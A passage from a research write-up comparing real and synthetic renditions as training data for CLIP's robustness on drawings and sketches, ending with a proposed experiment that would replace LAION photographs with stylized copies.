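| Real renditions of all kinds | CLIP | Seven cleaned test sets | 17.8 | 40.8 |

The largest gain comes from real renditions of all kinds, but this does not show that a real drawing helps more than a synthetic one. The experiment with real renditions used 13 million of them, roughly ten times the number of generated images in the Stable Diffusion experiment, and tested CLIP on a mixture of paintings, clip art, sketches and other styles. The starting scores are similar, but they come from different tests, so a score of 20% does not mean the same thing in each.

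The table does show that altered photographs can produce substantial gains without drawings of the objects, as they also did on ImageNet-R. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable but scarce. Geng and colleagues found that retrieved real images matched or beat generated ones, though only on photographs.

*SketchingReality* (2026) describes a system that turns sketches into realistic pictures. It reports that training on synthetic sketches alone was good enough for inputs that resembled edge maps. On freehand sketches, which distort objects and leave things out, this version did clearly worse than one also trained on real freehand sketches. A classifier might have the same difficulty, but it may cope better with missing or crooked lines because it only has to name the object.

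### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have added stylized or generated renditions to LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million natural images, and compared them with real renditions. The ImageNet experiments approximate half of this comparison, because ImageNet contains few renditions, but they lack a matching network trained on real renditions of the same classes.

A direct test would be to replace the same 13 million LAION photographs with stylized copies, reuse the cleaned test sets, and compare the results with CLIP's existing scores of 17.81% without renditions and 40.78% with real ones. If stylized copies brought accuracy close to 40%, painted surfaces would be enough to explain most of the benefit of real renditions. If accuracy stayed near 18%, real renditions would have to provide something else, such as the shapes artists draw or a wider range of styles. Copies restyled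 with other photographs would show whether the styles need to come from art.

Generated renditions would be harder to test fairly, because Stable Diffusion was trained on renditions in LAION. A generator trained only on natural images would avoid this problem, but it might not be able to produce renditions.

Replacing Kempf and colleagues' real clip art, paintings, infographics and quickdraw images with stylized photographs of the same classes would show how much of the 10.6-point gain on sketches depends on real art. The training would take a manageable amount of compute. The LAION team trained about 28 CLIP models in roughly 8,000 GPU hours, and Kempf and colleagues' smaller models would need even less.
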